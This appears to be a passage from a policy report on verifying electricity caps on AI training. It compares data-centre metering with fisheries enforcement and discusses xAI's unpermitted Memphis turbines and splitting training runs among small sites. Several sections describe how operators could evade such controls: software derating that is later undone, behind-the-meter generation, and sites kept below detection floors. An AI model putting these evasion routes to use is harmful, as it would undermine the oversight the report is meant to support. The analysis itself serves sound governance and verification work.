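Most inspections happen where inspectors cannot see fish being discarded. Of the 367,227 inspections that EU member states reported from 2020 to 2024, half were in port and only a quarter were at sea. The EU had about 70,000 licensed boats, so on average a boat could expect an inspection at sea about once every four years. By January 2028, boats of 18 metres or more with a high risk of discarding must carry cameras.

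Even the landing figures are less certain than they should be. The European Commission found boats and ports that did not weigh all their fish or used unapproved scales. Regulators should be able to spot some false reports by automatically comparing logbooks with other records, but only eight of 22 member states had fully working systems for this, and seven had none.

Limiting AI training by counting only the computation that went into released models would be like measuring a catch only at the dock. A developer could leave out failed runs and models that it kept for internal use. A meter on the whole site avoids this, because it measures all the electricity that passes through it, whether or not the training produces a usable model. A verifier would still need other evidence that no electricity reaches the chips by another route.

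### Transponder gaps

Satellite tracking can show where a boat has been if it works throughout the trip. Many fishing boats carry transponders that broadcast their position, mainly to prevent collisions. In *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels*, Welch and colleagues (2022) looked for gaps in these broadcasts that weak satellite reception was unlikely to explain. They identified more than 55,000 suspected cases of crews deliberately switching off transponders between 2017 and 2019, which hid up to 6% of fishing boats' activity. The gaps were concentrated off Argentina and West Africa and in the north-west Pacific, all areas where governments worry about illegal fishing.

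But a gap in transponder data does not prove a violation, because some skippers switch off their transponders to hide a good fishing ground from competitors or to avoid pirates. By the time investigators look into a gap, the boat may be hundreds of kilometres away.

A data centre operator has few comparable excuses for a missing meter signal. Inspectors know where the site is and can visit it the same day if the agreement lets them in. They can also seal a second meter that stores readings locally, so a break in communications would only delay the data. The missing-data rule suggested earlier, which counts every missing hour at full rated power, would then apply only when both records fail.

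### Cameras in British Columbia

The most successful monitoring of fishing at sea checks the skipper's records against video. Since 2006, Canada has required hook-and-line and trap boats fishing for groundfish (species that live near the seabed, such as halibut and rockfish) off British Columbia to carry cameras or a human observer on every trip. The skipper records each haul in a logbook, including fish thrown back. Sensors on the fishing gear and a GPS receiver show when the boat was fishing, so gaps in the video are easy to spot. Independent monitors also count and weigh the catch at every landing.

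Watching all the video would be slow and expensive. *The Advantages of an Audit over a Census Approach to the Review of Video Imagery in Fishery Monitoring* (Stanley et al., 2011) describes an alternative in which reviewers pick about 10% of the hauls from each trip at random, count the fish on the video and compare their count with the logbook. If the two are close enough, the logbook becomes the official record for the whole trip. If not, the reviewers may watch all the video at the skipper's expense. Skippers therefore have a good reason to keep an accurate logbook, and regulators get a usable record of every haul with about a tenth of the viewing time.

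Like the repeat readings in Gujarat, these random checks work best against repeated cheating. A skipper who falsifies only one of 20 hauls has a 90% chance of escaping detection if the reviewers check two.

Large training runs last long enough for such sampling to be effective. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example would take 100,000 H100s 29 days, or 8% of a year. Suppose the verifier stores a detailed power record for the whole year and examines five-minute windows picked at random. With 30 windows, the chance that they all miss the run is about 8%, and with 100 it is about 1 in 4,000. This is much better than repeating a fifth of all monthly readings. The calculation assumes that an auditor who examines a window within the run will recognise the undeclared work, which is harder than sampling such a window.

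A computer could search the entire power record for the rhythm of training, so sampling would matter most for checks that take more work. The best candidate for sampling is a check in which the verifier reruns declared work on its own hardware, which greatly reduces the bound on hidden compute if the verifier also knows the chips' clock speed. The operator would have to keep enough data to rerun any part of its declared work, just as a boat has to keep all its video, and must not know in advance which parts the verifier will choose.

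### Certified and measured engine power

The EU's limits on engine power are the closest precedent for an agreement that limits data centres by their rated megawatts. They have worked badly, because for many years regulators relied on certificates and seldom measured the engines.

A fishing boat often has an engine that could produce more power than its licence allows. Installers can derate the engine (reduce its maximum power) by changing its mechanical parts or electronic settings, for example by limiting the fuel injected in each cycle. The licence then shows the lower figure. If the change is easy to undo, the owner can restore the original power after the inspection.

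A study for the European Commission in 2019 compared certified power with measured power. Consultants temporarily attached strain gauges to the propeller shaft to measure its torque, or twisting force, and used another instrument to measure its speed. Power follows from the two:

power = 2π × turns per second × torque

For instance, a shaft that turns three times a second with a torque of 26,500 newton-metres delivers about 500 kW. The consultants took measurements with boats steaming at maximum engine speed and, in some tests, fishing or pulling against a fixed point.

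Siggins (2019), in *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power*, reports inspections of 68 boats in 14 countries. Measured engine power exceeded certified power in 51% of the inspections. Another 16% of boats showed indirect signs of breaking the rules, such as seals that did not match the certified settings, and 35% showed no signs.

These figures do not measure how common the problem was across the EU fleet. The consultants were partly following up complaints about some Spanish boats and one Irish boat, which would tend to raise the rate. Other problems would tend to lower it. The consultants suspected that local authorities had warned Irish owners about the visits, which were supposed to be unannounced, though Ireland's fisheries authority says they were. On one Irish boat, the consultants found signs that someone had tampered with the engine settings before the test. Its master then refused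 to go above 72% of full propeller pitch, the blade angle that determines how hard the engine has to work.

That refusal points to a basic problem with testing capacity. An inspector who measures 400 kW knows that the engine can produce at least that much, but it might be able to produce 600. To find the maximum, the inspector needs the owner to run the engine at full power. Many inspectors could not insist on this. Authorities in Germany, Ireland and Scotland doubted that their own officials had the legal power to make such measurements, one French boat evaded inspection, and the consultants never managed to test a boat in Greece. Only 11 of the 15 countries studied had a sampling plan for checking engines.

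Campaigners argue that the problem has continued. Oceana's *Engines Under Control* (2025) examined 50 boats on Spain's Mediterranean coast and concluded that 94% appeared to have more power than their certificates stated, in one case up to eight times as much. Together the boats were certified for 14,393 horsepower but actually had 32,980, according to Oceanographic Magazine's *Engine fraud is undermining Spanish sustainable fishing efforts*. Oceana, a conservation group, based its estimates on interviews, dockside observation and documents, so they are weaker evidence than shaft measurements. They do match some fishers' accounts. One told the Green European Journal that his family's previous boat had over 1,000 horsepower and a licence for 500. On Oceana's estimates, if the 50 boats had an allowance in kilowatt-days, they could use about 2.3 times as much as the official figures showed.

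Oceana also implicates engine makers, installers and certification bodies. Like the audit reports in Gujarat, a certificate is weak evidence if the people who issue it benefit from a false figure.

The 2019 study recommended sealing engine settings or measuring power continuously, according to Changeur, in *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*. The European Commission's 2025 guidance covers these and several other checks, most of which have an equivalent at a data centre:

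| Check on a fishing boat | Possible equivalent at a data centre |
|---|---|
| Question an engine that is much too powerful for the boat | Compare the chips' total rated power with the site's limit |
| Test the engine before installation | Measure sample servers at full load |
| Seal or lock the settings that limit power | Disconnect surplus chips, or lock their power settings |
| Measure power in a sea trial | Run the whole site at full load with the verifier's meters attached |
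| Monitor high-risk boats continuously | Meter the chips' power supply continuously |

From January 2028, almost nine years after the study, the EU will require continuous monitoring of engine power on high-risk boats, in effect moving from certified to metered power.

An AI agreement should use metering from the start. In the earlier example of a site with 130 MW of hardware and a 100 MW cap, the operator could comply by using software to limit each chip's power, a form of derating, and remove the limit later. A certificate from the day of the inspection would still list 100 MW, while a meter would show the increase immediately. Disconnecting the surplus chips has a further advantage here, since reconnecting thousands of them takes longer than changing a setting and is easier for an inspector to see.

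Where power is measured matters for engines too. *Control of Fisheries*, a set of EU rules retained in UK law, lets inspectors measure power at the most accessible point between the engine and the propeller. The certificate refers to power at the engine, so inspectors have to add back gearbox losses before comparing their measurement with it. An agreement on data centres would need similar corrections for cooling and power conversion, and operators would have a strong incentive to argue for corrections that favour them.

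### Differences between fishing boats and data centres

Data centres are easier to monitor than fishing boats in several ways. They stay in one place, and a verifier can install permanent instruments. A boat can register under the flag of a less strict country and keep fishing in the same waters, while moving a 130 MW data centre would take months. There are also few frontier data centres in the world, and each draws enough power to attract attention, whereas the EU alone has tens of thousands of fishing boats, many too small for the full reporting rules.

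Chips can also be counted far more precisely than fish. Nobody knows exactly how many tuna are in the ocean, so a regulator cannot work out an unreported catch by subtracting the fish that remain. AI chips come from a small number of factories, which could record every one. If the factories had shipped a million chips and declared sites held 900,000, a verifier would know to look for the other 100,000, some of which would be broken or in storage.

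The verifier of an AI agreement, however, could not count on a later sale to expose a false report. The missing tuna and Rafael's dabs both left sales records because someone had to sell the fish. The developer of a trained model can copy it over a network, use it privately and never sell access to it, and a government that trained one in secret would have even less reason to let anyone else see it. The verifier would therefore have to look for evidence in what goes into the data centre, such as chips, cooling equipment and electricity.

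## On-site generation and the place of the meter

The fourth premise is that meters record all the electricity that reaches the chips. The utility's meter used to do this well enough, because data centres bought nearly all their power and started their own generators only in emergencies. Many of the largest new AI sites now plan to generate their own power, and some already run without a grid connection.

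### How electricity reaches the chips

A large data centre takes high-voltage power from the utility at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. A main switchboard then divides the supply between the computers and everything else, mostly cooling. In the typical layout Greenberg (2007) described, the computers' share passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and then through distribution units to the racks. The UPS's batteries keep the racks running while a backup generator starts.

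Behind-the-meter generation is electricity made on the user's side of the utility meter, which that meter does not record. Suppose the site with 130 MW of IT power needs another 26 MW for cooling and losses, and gets 60 MW of the total from its own gas turbines. The reading then depends on the metering boundary:

| Where the meter is | Reading (MW) | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Utility connection | 96 | everything the site generates itself |
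| Turbine output | 60 | grid power and any other generators |
| Main switchboard, after all sources join | 156 | any cable that bypasses the switchboard |
| Cables that feed the racks | 130 | cooling, and any rack on another cable |
| The chips alone | up to 70 | processors, memory and network equipment elsewhere in the racks |

Mission Critical, a trade magazine, defines a data centre's total power as the power entering at the utility connection. By that definition, the site in the example would comply with a 100 MW cap while drawing 156 MW. Over a year at full power, its turbines would supply about 526,000 MWh that the utility would not record, enough for nearly five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, including cooling.

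### How much capacity supplies itself

Developers build their own power plants mainly because a grid connection takes so long, up to seven years in northern Virginia according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*. Thomas's firm Cleanview, which tracks US energy projects, estimates that an AI data centre earns $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so an inefficient generator can easily pay for itself if it lets the site open a year or two earlier.

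By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at US data centres, totalling over 115 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW), according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Cleanview counted 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction. In June it had counted about 2 GW in operation, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites near Memphis. At full output all year, 4.9 GW would produce about 43 TWh, almost 9% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. Actual output is presumably lower, because sites without a grid connection need spare generators to cover breakdowns.

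Many of the announced plants may never be built. The research firm BloombergNEF counts 181 GW of gas plants proposed alongside data centres worldwide, 165 GW of it in the US, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) notes that the figure is not a forecast. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes local opposition and doubts about reliability. Thomas, cited by Human Progress, estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 35 GW of the 115 GW planned would be built, which is still seven times the capacity operating today.

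Vantage Data Centers' site in Sterling, Virginia, which is about the size of the 130 MW example, already generates its own power. The local utility said it could not connect the site for many years, so the company brought in eight gas turbines with a total capacity of 132 MW. They have supplied all the site's power since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. A verifier could not learn the site's consumption from the utility. Vantage eventually plans to connect to the grid, but if it kept the turbines running after that, the utility's meter would measure only part of the load.

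Since so many companies have an ordinary commercial reason to generate their own power, a verifier can't treat it as a sign of evasion.

### The turbines at Memphis

xAI, the developer of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, ran dozens of turbines without permits at two sites. Nobody was enforcing an electricity limit there, but the case shows how outsiders find out about a private power supply and how long it takes them.

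xAI announced its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents opponents of the project, gives a timeline of what followed in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Residents were the first to notice the turbines. On 1 August, SELC asked the county health department for any permits for them, and the department had none. The first chips started running about a month later.

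In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. SELC arranged a flight over the site in April, and the photographs showed 35. When the mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running, SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 running. xAI later removed the turbines that had no permit, and in July the county approved the other 15.

*We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), credits the flights alone with the discovery of xAI's turbines. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), however, residents and the records request had already revealed that xAI was using turbines without permits, and the flights showed how many there were and that they were running. By then the site's chips had been operating for about seven months, long enough for its 100,000 H100-equivalents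 to have completed seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

The second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Inspectors who searched only the data centre's grounds would miss it. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the plant's turbines would need no permits, because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The first public sign that they were running came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

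The known size of the plant then kept growing. In January 2026, xAI said it was running 27 turbines without permits. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW. By July, 59 turbines lacked federal permits, according to correspondence between regulators and xAI's representatives that Reuters obtained (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reports that Mississippi regulators counted 69 temporary turbines that month and puts the plant's capacity at about 1,775 MW. The difference between 495 and 1,775 MW could supply eight sites like the 130 MW example, including their cooling.

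State officials evidently had better figures than the public. An international verifier might have had trouble getting them, because the federal government sided with the company. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security, but the court refused. At the end of October the judge ruled that the turbines did not qualify for an exemption as "mobile sources", though she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

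### The White House pledge

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to pay for the generation and grid upgrades their data centres need, so that household electricity bills would not rise. By July the administration was preparing to ask utilities, data centre operators and state governors for a similar promise, according to *The White House’s next AI energy pledge targets the utilities* (Stanciuc, 2026).

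The pledge concerns who pays for a power plant and does not require the plant to be at the data centre. A company could keep its promise by funding a plant elsewhere on the grid, and the utility would then still meter all the electricity the data centre used. But a company that must pay for a plant anyway has less reason to wait years for a grid connection. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such policies may make off-grid generation seem normal.

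An undeclared site could escape a search of utility records by generating all its own power, because it would put no load on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider this search fairly easy to defeat at any scale.

Backup generators create a different problem, because when a data centre switches to them, the utility meter shows a sudden drop but the chips may carry on at full power. *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes* (Cai, Plautz and Bikales, 2026) describes a February draft of the pledge that asked companies to use some of their backup generation to support the grid in emergencies. Such drops already happen by accident. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov) cites events in which data centres moved to backup generation and about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid. If an agreement required a site to shut down, a zero reading from the utility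 meter would therefore not prove that it had.

### What else gives a power plant away

A data centre's own power plant leaves other evidence, which varies in how much it depends on the host state:

| Evidence | What it shows | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gas deliveries | how much electricity the plant could have generated | the gas supplier, and usually the host state |
| Air permits | number, model and capacity of generators | the host state, unless it publishes them |
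| Equipment orders | how much generating capacity a buyer has acquired | manufacturers and their governments |
| Satellite images | generators in the open, and construction | none |
| Photographs and thermal images from aircraft | number of generators, and which are running | the host state, which controls its airspace |
| Noise | that something is running | residents who are free to complain |

Only gas records measure energy. If a turbine converts 35% of the energy in its fuel to electricity, a 130 MW plant burns roughly 900,000 cubic metres of gas a day. Delivering that much as liquefied gas would take more than 30 road tankers a day, so the plant almost has to be on a pipeline. The gas company then keeps a record that the data centre's operator does not control, much as the utility does for grid power. This record is less useful if the same pipeline supplies other customers nearby, and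 it does not exist for a site that runs on hydroelectric or nuclear power.

Air permits are very informative where they exist. Cleanview has found turbine models and capacities in them that developers left out of their press releases. But xAI operated without permits for months, and a 2025 Ohio law lets a developer get approval for an on-site plant in 45 days with no public notice or hearing.

Equipment orders could be a useful check because large turbines come from few manufacturers. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generation. But the shortage of large turbines weakens this check, because developers now buy whatever they can get, including refurbished turbines and the kind of engines normally used in cruise ships. One plant for Meta in El Paso will use 813 small generators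 of 450 kW each. Manufacturers sell machines of that size to many kinds of customers, so an order for a few dozen would not stand out.

Satellites can photograph generators without anyone's permission. Cleanview used commercial satellite images to count nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites. It also used them to find that a plant in West Jordan, Utah, one of the largest of its kind in the country, had started running with almost no press coverage. In both cases the generators stood outdoors and nobody was trying to hide them. Satellites that measure pollution give a weaker signal. SELC cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after Colossus 1 began operating, which a verifier could easily miss without knowing where to look.

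A thermal image shows that a turbine is hot, but not how many megawatt-hours it has produced since the last flight. Except for gas records, this evidence is therefore better for finding a power plant than for enforcing an energy allowance.

### Metering the load

The most direct remedy is to put the verifier's meters on the cables that feed the racks. The racks draw the same power whether it comes from the grid, a turbine or a battery, so the verifier no longer has to find and meter every source. The verifier also doesn't have to correct the total for cooling.

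US federal agencies already use similar measurements. Traber, Greenberg and colleagues, in *M&V Guidelines*, give advice on data centres for contracts in which a company makes improvements that save energy and has to show that the savings are real. For new computing equipment, they recommend measuring five things:

- the amount of computing that the equipment does
- the power that the equipment draws
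- the power lost on the way to it
- the power that the cooling system uses
- the temperature and humidity outside, which affect cooling

One recommendation for a new UPS is to meter both its input and output. Meters might take a reading every 15, 30 or 60 minutes, with a review every month or quarter. The customer approves the list of measurements in advance and witnesses the work. In an AI agreement, the verifier would take the customer's role.

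Some of this guidance would be too lax for a treaty. To save money, Traber and colleagues allow contractors to meter a random sample of the computing equipment, large enough to estimate the total to within 10% with 90% confidence. At the 130 MW site, 10% is 13 MW, enough to power 10,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months. A treaty verifier would therefore have to meter every rack feed. Readings every 15 minutes would be enough to enforce an energy allowance, but far too infrequent to distinguish training from inference. The guidance also adds no data-centre rules for on-site generation or batteries, so negotiators would have to write them.

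The verifier could also meter the supply and check that the two sides agree:

grid power + on-site generation + battery discharge = racks + cooling and other equipment + battery charging + losses

If the right-hand side is larger, the site has a source that the verifier has not metered. If the left-hand side is larger, some equipment is drawing power from an unmetered cable. With meters accurate to 1%, errors at a 156 MW site could hide about 3 MW. That could power about 2,400 H100s, which would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

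An unmetered generator wired directly to unmetered racks would appear on neither side of the equation. Inspectors would have to find those racks by tracing cables and counting equipment, but the cooling system could help them. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, and in many data centres chilled water carries it away:

heat removed = water flow × 4.2 × temperature rise

The result is in kilowatts when the flow is in kilograms per second and the temperature is in degrees Celsius. Removing 130 MW of heat with a 10 °C rise in water temperature takes about 3.1 tonnes of water a second. Another 13 MW of hidden racks on the same system would need 10% more water or a larger temperature rise. Traber and colleagues already recommend continuous records of flow and temperature when a contractor improves a site's cooling towers. The check would miss racks with their own cooling and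 would be less accurate at a site that also cools its equipment with outside air.

Metering the load requires much more access than reading a utility meter. The verifier has to enter the building, install instruments on the rack feeds and come back to inspect them. If each feed carried 2 MW, the 130 MW site would need 65 meters instead of one or two. A host government might refuse entry, particularly if its armed forces use the site. The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025.

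Detailed readings also reveal how fully a company uses its chips and when it starts or stops a large job. A verifier could limit this disclosure by keeping the detailed record in a sealed unit on the site and taking away only monthly totals, which would be enough to check an energy allowance. Detecting training would require some analysis of the fast readings, but software inside the sealed unit could do this and report only the result, if both sides trusted the software.

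### What operators already have to disclose

The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, equivalent to fewer than 400 H100s, to report their energy use every year. This threshold covers any site that could matter for frontier training. But operators supply the figures themselves, and an annual total could arrive months after a 29-day run finished.

US reporting is mostly voluntary. In 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, began a pilot survey of 196 data centre operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around northern Virginia. The survey covers energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. The agency plans a second survey that would include behind-the-meter generation, and has said it eventually wants to run a compulsory national one. As Maksimov points out, no law or formal rule yet commits it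 to doing so. NERC's reliability standards, which bind power companies, do not apply to data centres.

Companies voluntarily publish little about their electricity use. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major AI data centre operators, in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centres separately from the rest of the company. A total for Amazon, for instance, could include its warehouses and grocery shops.

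Maksimov wants Congress to make reporting compulsory and to require that reports cover on-site generation and the split between training and inference. This would give a treaty verifier a useful list of sites and a baseline for each, but the operator would still supply the figures. A treaty would need independent meters, a right of entry and figures at least every month. Maksimov suggests the agency could protect trade secrets by anonymising and combining the data before publishing it. Grid planners could use the combined data, but a verifier needs the figures for each named site, so a treaty would have to protect trade secrets by restricting who sees those figures.

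## Splitting a training run among small sites

Rules for large facilities usually have a size threshold so that regulators don't have to inspect small ones. The fifth premise is that a developer cannot escape an electricity limit by splitting a training run among sites below that threshold.

The 130 MW site in the earlier examples has 100,000 H100s. The same chips would fit into 13 sites of 10 MW, with about 7,700 chips each, or 130 sites of 1 MW, with about 770 each. If the chips worked together as well as they do on one campus, they would still finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days and use 91 GWh. But each 10 MW site would use only 7 GWh, and each 1 MW site only 0.7 GWh. All of these sites would be well under a 100 MW site cap.

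An agreement needs a rule for adding together the electricity use of small declared sites. If some sites are hidden, the verifier has to find them before it can include them in the total.

### The smallest site a search can find

The detection floor is the facility size below which a search method cannot reliably find an undeclared data centre. For satellite images, Koopmanschap and Barten put it at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Data centres of that size are identifiable by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre might occupy only 2,000 square metres, and few other buildings that size have such large cooling equipment. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket.

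The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin, since it comes from one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest detectable site could be somewhat below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public research describes.

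Sites also become harder to find in electricity records at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Thirteen more would add 1–4% to that total. An inspector could visit every site on such a list, along with the smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines that have similar loads. The same estimate puts 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. A steady load of 1 MW could also be a large hospital, a cold store or a telephone exchange, so a search for 130 such sites would return a very large number of unrelated buildings.

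These figures assume that no operator is trying to hide its sites. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. At 1.3 kW per chip, a site of 100,000 would draw as much power as the whole 130 MW site.

Splitting a training run gives the verifier more chances to find a site. If each of 130 hidden sites had only a 5% chance of discovery, and those chances were independent, the probability that all of them would escape detection would be about 1 in 800. In practice the chances would be correlated, because a search method that cannot detect one 1 MW site will probably miss the others for the same reason. Finding one site would also reveal less than 1% of the chips, though its staff and records might lead inspectors to the rest.

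Several proposed thresholds are well below the detection floor. Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set thresholds by number of chips or by computing speed. The table converts these thresholds to power, assuming 990 trillion operations per second and 1.3 kW for each H100.

| Proposed threshold | What happens above it | H100s | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | monitoring | 16 | 0.02 |
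| 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | licence required | 100 | 0.13 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | licence required | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | ban | 10,000 | 13 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP per second | ban | 100,000 | 130 |

Satellites could help enforce the two bans, but a verifier would need other evidence to find sites that should be licensed or monitored. The proposal with the 16-chip threshold also bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A single 1 MW site could complete a run of that size in 38 days. The same site would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer would have to split the run among many such sites.

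### How far training across distant sites has come

Splitting a training run among distant sites used to be impractical because links between cities were too slow for chips that exchange results at every training step. Developers have found two ways around this.

One way to split a training run among sites is to build much faster links between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical 10 GW training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. It estimates that the run would take at most 5% longer than on one campus and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. Google had already split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and NVIDIA had tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

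The other way is to exchange results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the result. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used such a method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over network links that ordinary data centres could already have. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over such links. In separate tests, models trained this way scored 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

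The largest such run with published details produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Volunteers trained it over ordinary internet connections in return for rewards (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Up to 20 volunteers contributed at any one time, and at least 70 over the whole run. They alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging results for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained conventionally in 2023 on nearly twice as much text.

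Covenant-72B was impressive for a volunteer project, but much smaller than a frontier run. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. With 1.1 trillion tokens, Covenant-72B would have needed about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which the 130 MW site could do in under three and a half hours. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) estimated that the largest completed decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4. The computation used in such runs had been growing by about 20 times a year, compared with 5 times for frontier training. Epoch AI considers a frontier-scale run over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that such projects will gather enough chips this decade.

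Large companies have enough chips to split a training run among sites, and power and cooling limits now give them an ordinary reason to do so. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres. *PowerScale* (2026) cites Microsoft's "AI superfactory" as a system that already divides a model among sites. These sites are mostly far above the detection floor. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, the smallest has 300 MW. Frontier training is therefore becoming normal across several sites, but not across many small ones.

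### What splitting costs

With infrequent exchanges, the copies of the model drift apart between one exchange and the next, so some of the work is wasted. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. To make up for this, the developer would need 1.5 times as much. If every eightfold increase in the number of sites has the same effect, then:

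computation needed = computation at one site × (number of sites)^0.195

The exponent is log 1.5 / log 8, so the formula gives a factor of 1.65 for 13 sites and 2.6 for 130. The table applies these factors to the run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. For fast links, it uses the 5% maximum delay from Epoch AI's much larger example.

| Arrangement | Days | Energy before cooling (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| One site of 130 MW | 29 | 91 |
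| 13 sites of 10 MW, with fast dedicated links | up to 31 | up to 96 |
| 13 sites of 10 MW, with infrequent exchanges | 48 | 150 |
| 130 sites of 1 MW, with infrequent exchanges | 75 | 235 |

The last two rows are rough extrapolations and may be too pessimistic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of quality with eight groups of chips, for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and found that quality held up better as models grew. However, its experiments used only thousands of chips.

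A cap on each site's electricity use gives a developer a reason to split a training run. If splitting wastes computation, a budget of 200,000 MWh for the whole run would discourage it, because the developer would use more of the budget for the same result, and the version with 130 sites would exceed it. But the budget works only if the verifier knows which sites belong to the run.

### Size thresholds in carbon markets and fisheries

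Other regulators have had to decide which units to add together. The EU Emissions Trading System covers sites that burn fuel if their boilers, turbines and other burners have a combined rated thermal input (the energy in the fuel) of more than 20 MW. A factory therefore cannot avoid the system by installing three 8 MW boilers instead of one 24 MW boiler. Some data centres are covered solely because of their backup generators.

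However, the sum leaves out burners below 3 MW. Each of the 813 small generators planned for Meta in El Paso would burn only about 1.2 MW of gas. In the EU, a plant like that would apparently count as zero towards the threshold, despite a total thermal input of nearly 1,000 MW. The rule also applies to each site separately, so a company with 15 MW factories at two sites stays outside the market. It is hard to tell how many firms have deliberately stayed below 20 MW, since a factory with 19 MW of boilers may not need more heat.

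British fishing boats are a clearer case of designing to a threshold. The UK manages boats of 10 metres and under separately from longer ones. Most of these shorter boats fish from a shared, government-managed quota, and EU rules on detailed logbooks did not apply to boats under 10 metres. Some owners therefore ordered boats just short of 10 metres, but wide and powerful enough to catch as much as many longer boats. People in the industry call them "rule-beaters" or "super under-tens". Length had been a reasonable guide to how much a boat could catch, but it became less reliable once owners had a reason to build just under the limit.

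The missing logbooks made this harder to manage, because regulators knew least about the boats whose owners had worked hardest to keep them small. An AI agreement could avoid that mistake by requiring reports from sites far below the size at which its limit applies. With the EU's 500 kW threshold for energy reports, all 130 of the 1 MW sites would have to report, and a developer would have to split a 130 MW run among more than 260 sites to avoid reporting.

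### Four ways to add sites together

Once small sites are listed, the agreement needs a rule for when to count several of them as one. Suppose its limit applies to anything above 100 MW. A developer rents 26 MW, or 20,000 H100s, from each of five cloud companies and uses all of it to train one model. Each company provides the chips at a single site that draws 60 MW, and other customers use the remaining 34 MW.

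| What the rule adds together | Total it finds | Does the limit apply to the run? |
|---|---|---|
| All equipment at one site | 60 MW at each site | no |
| All sites with one owner | each cloud company's total | only indirectly, if the companies are large |
| Everything one customer uses | 130 MW | yes |
| Everything used to train one model | 130 MW | yes |

Adding by site, as the EU carbon market does, is the easiest method to check because an inspector can see where a site ends. It would stop a developer from dividing one campus into several small buildings with separate meters, but it would not stop it from splitting a training run among the five rented sites.

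Adding up electricity use by owner would cover any cloud company that used more than 100 MW in total, whether or not the developer was a customer. But each company's records would show only a 26 MW job. If the five companies were small and had no other sites, the rule would miss the run entirely.

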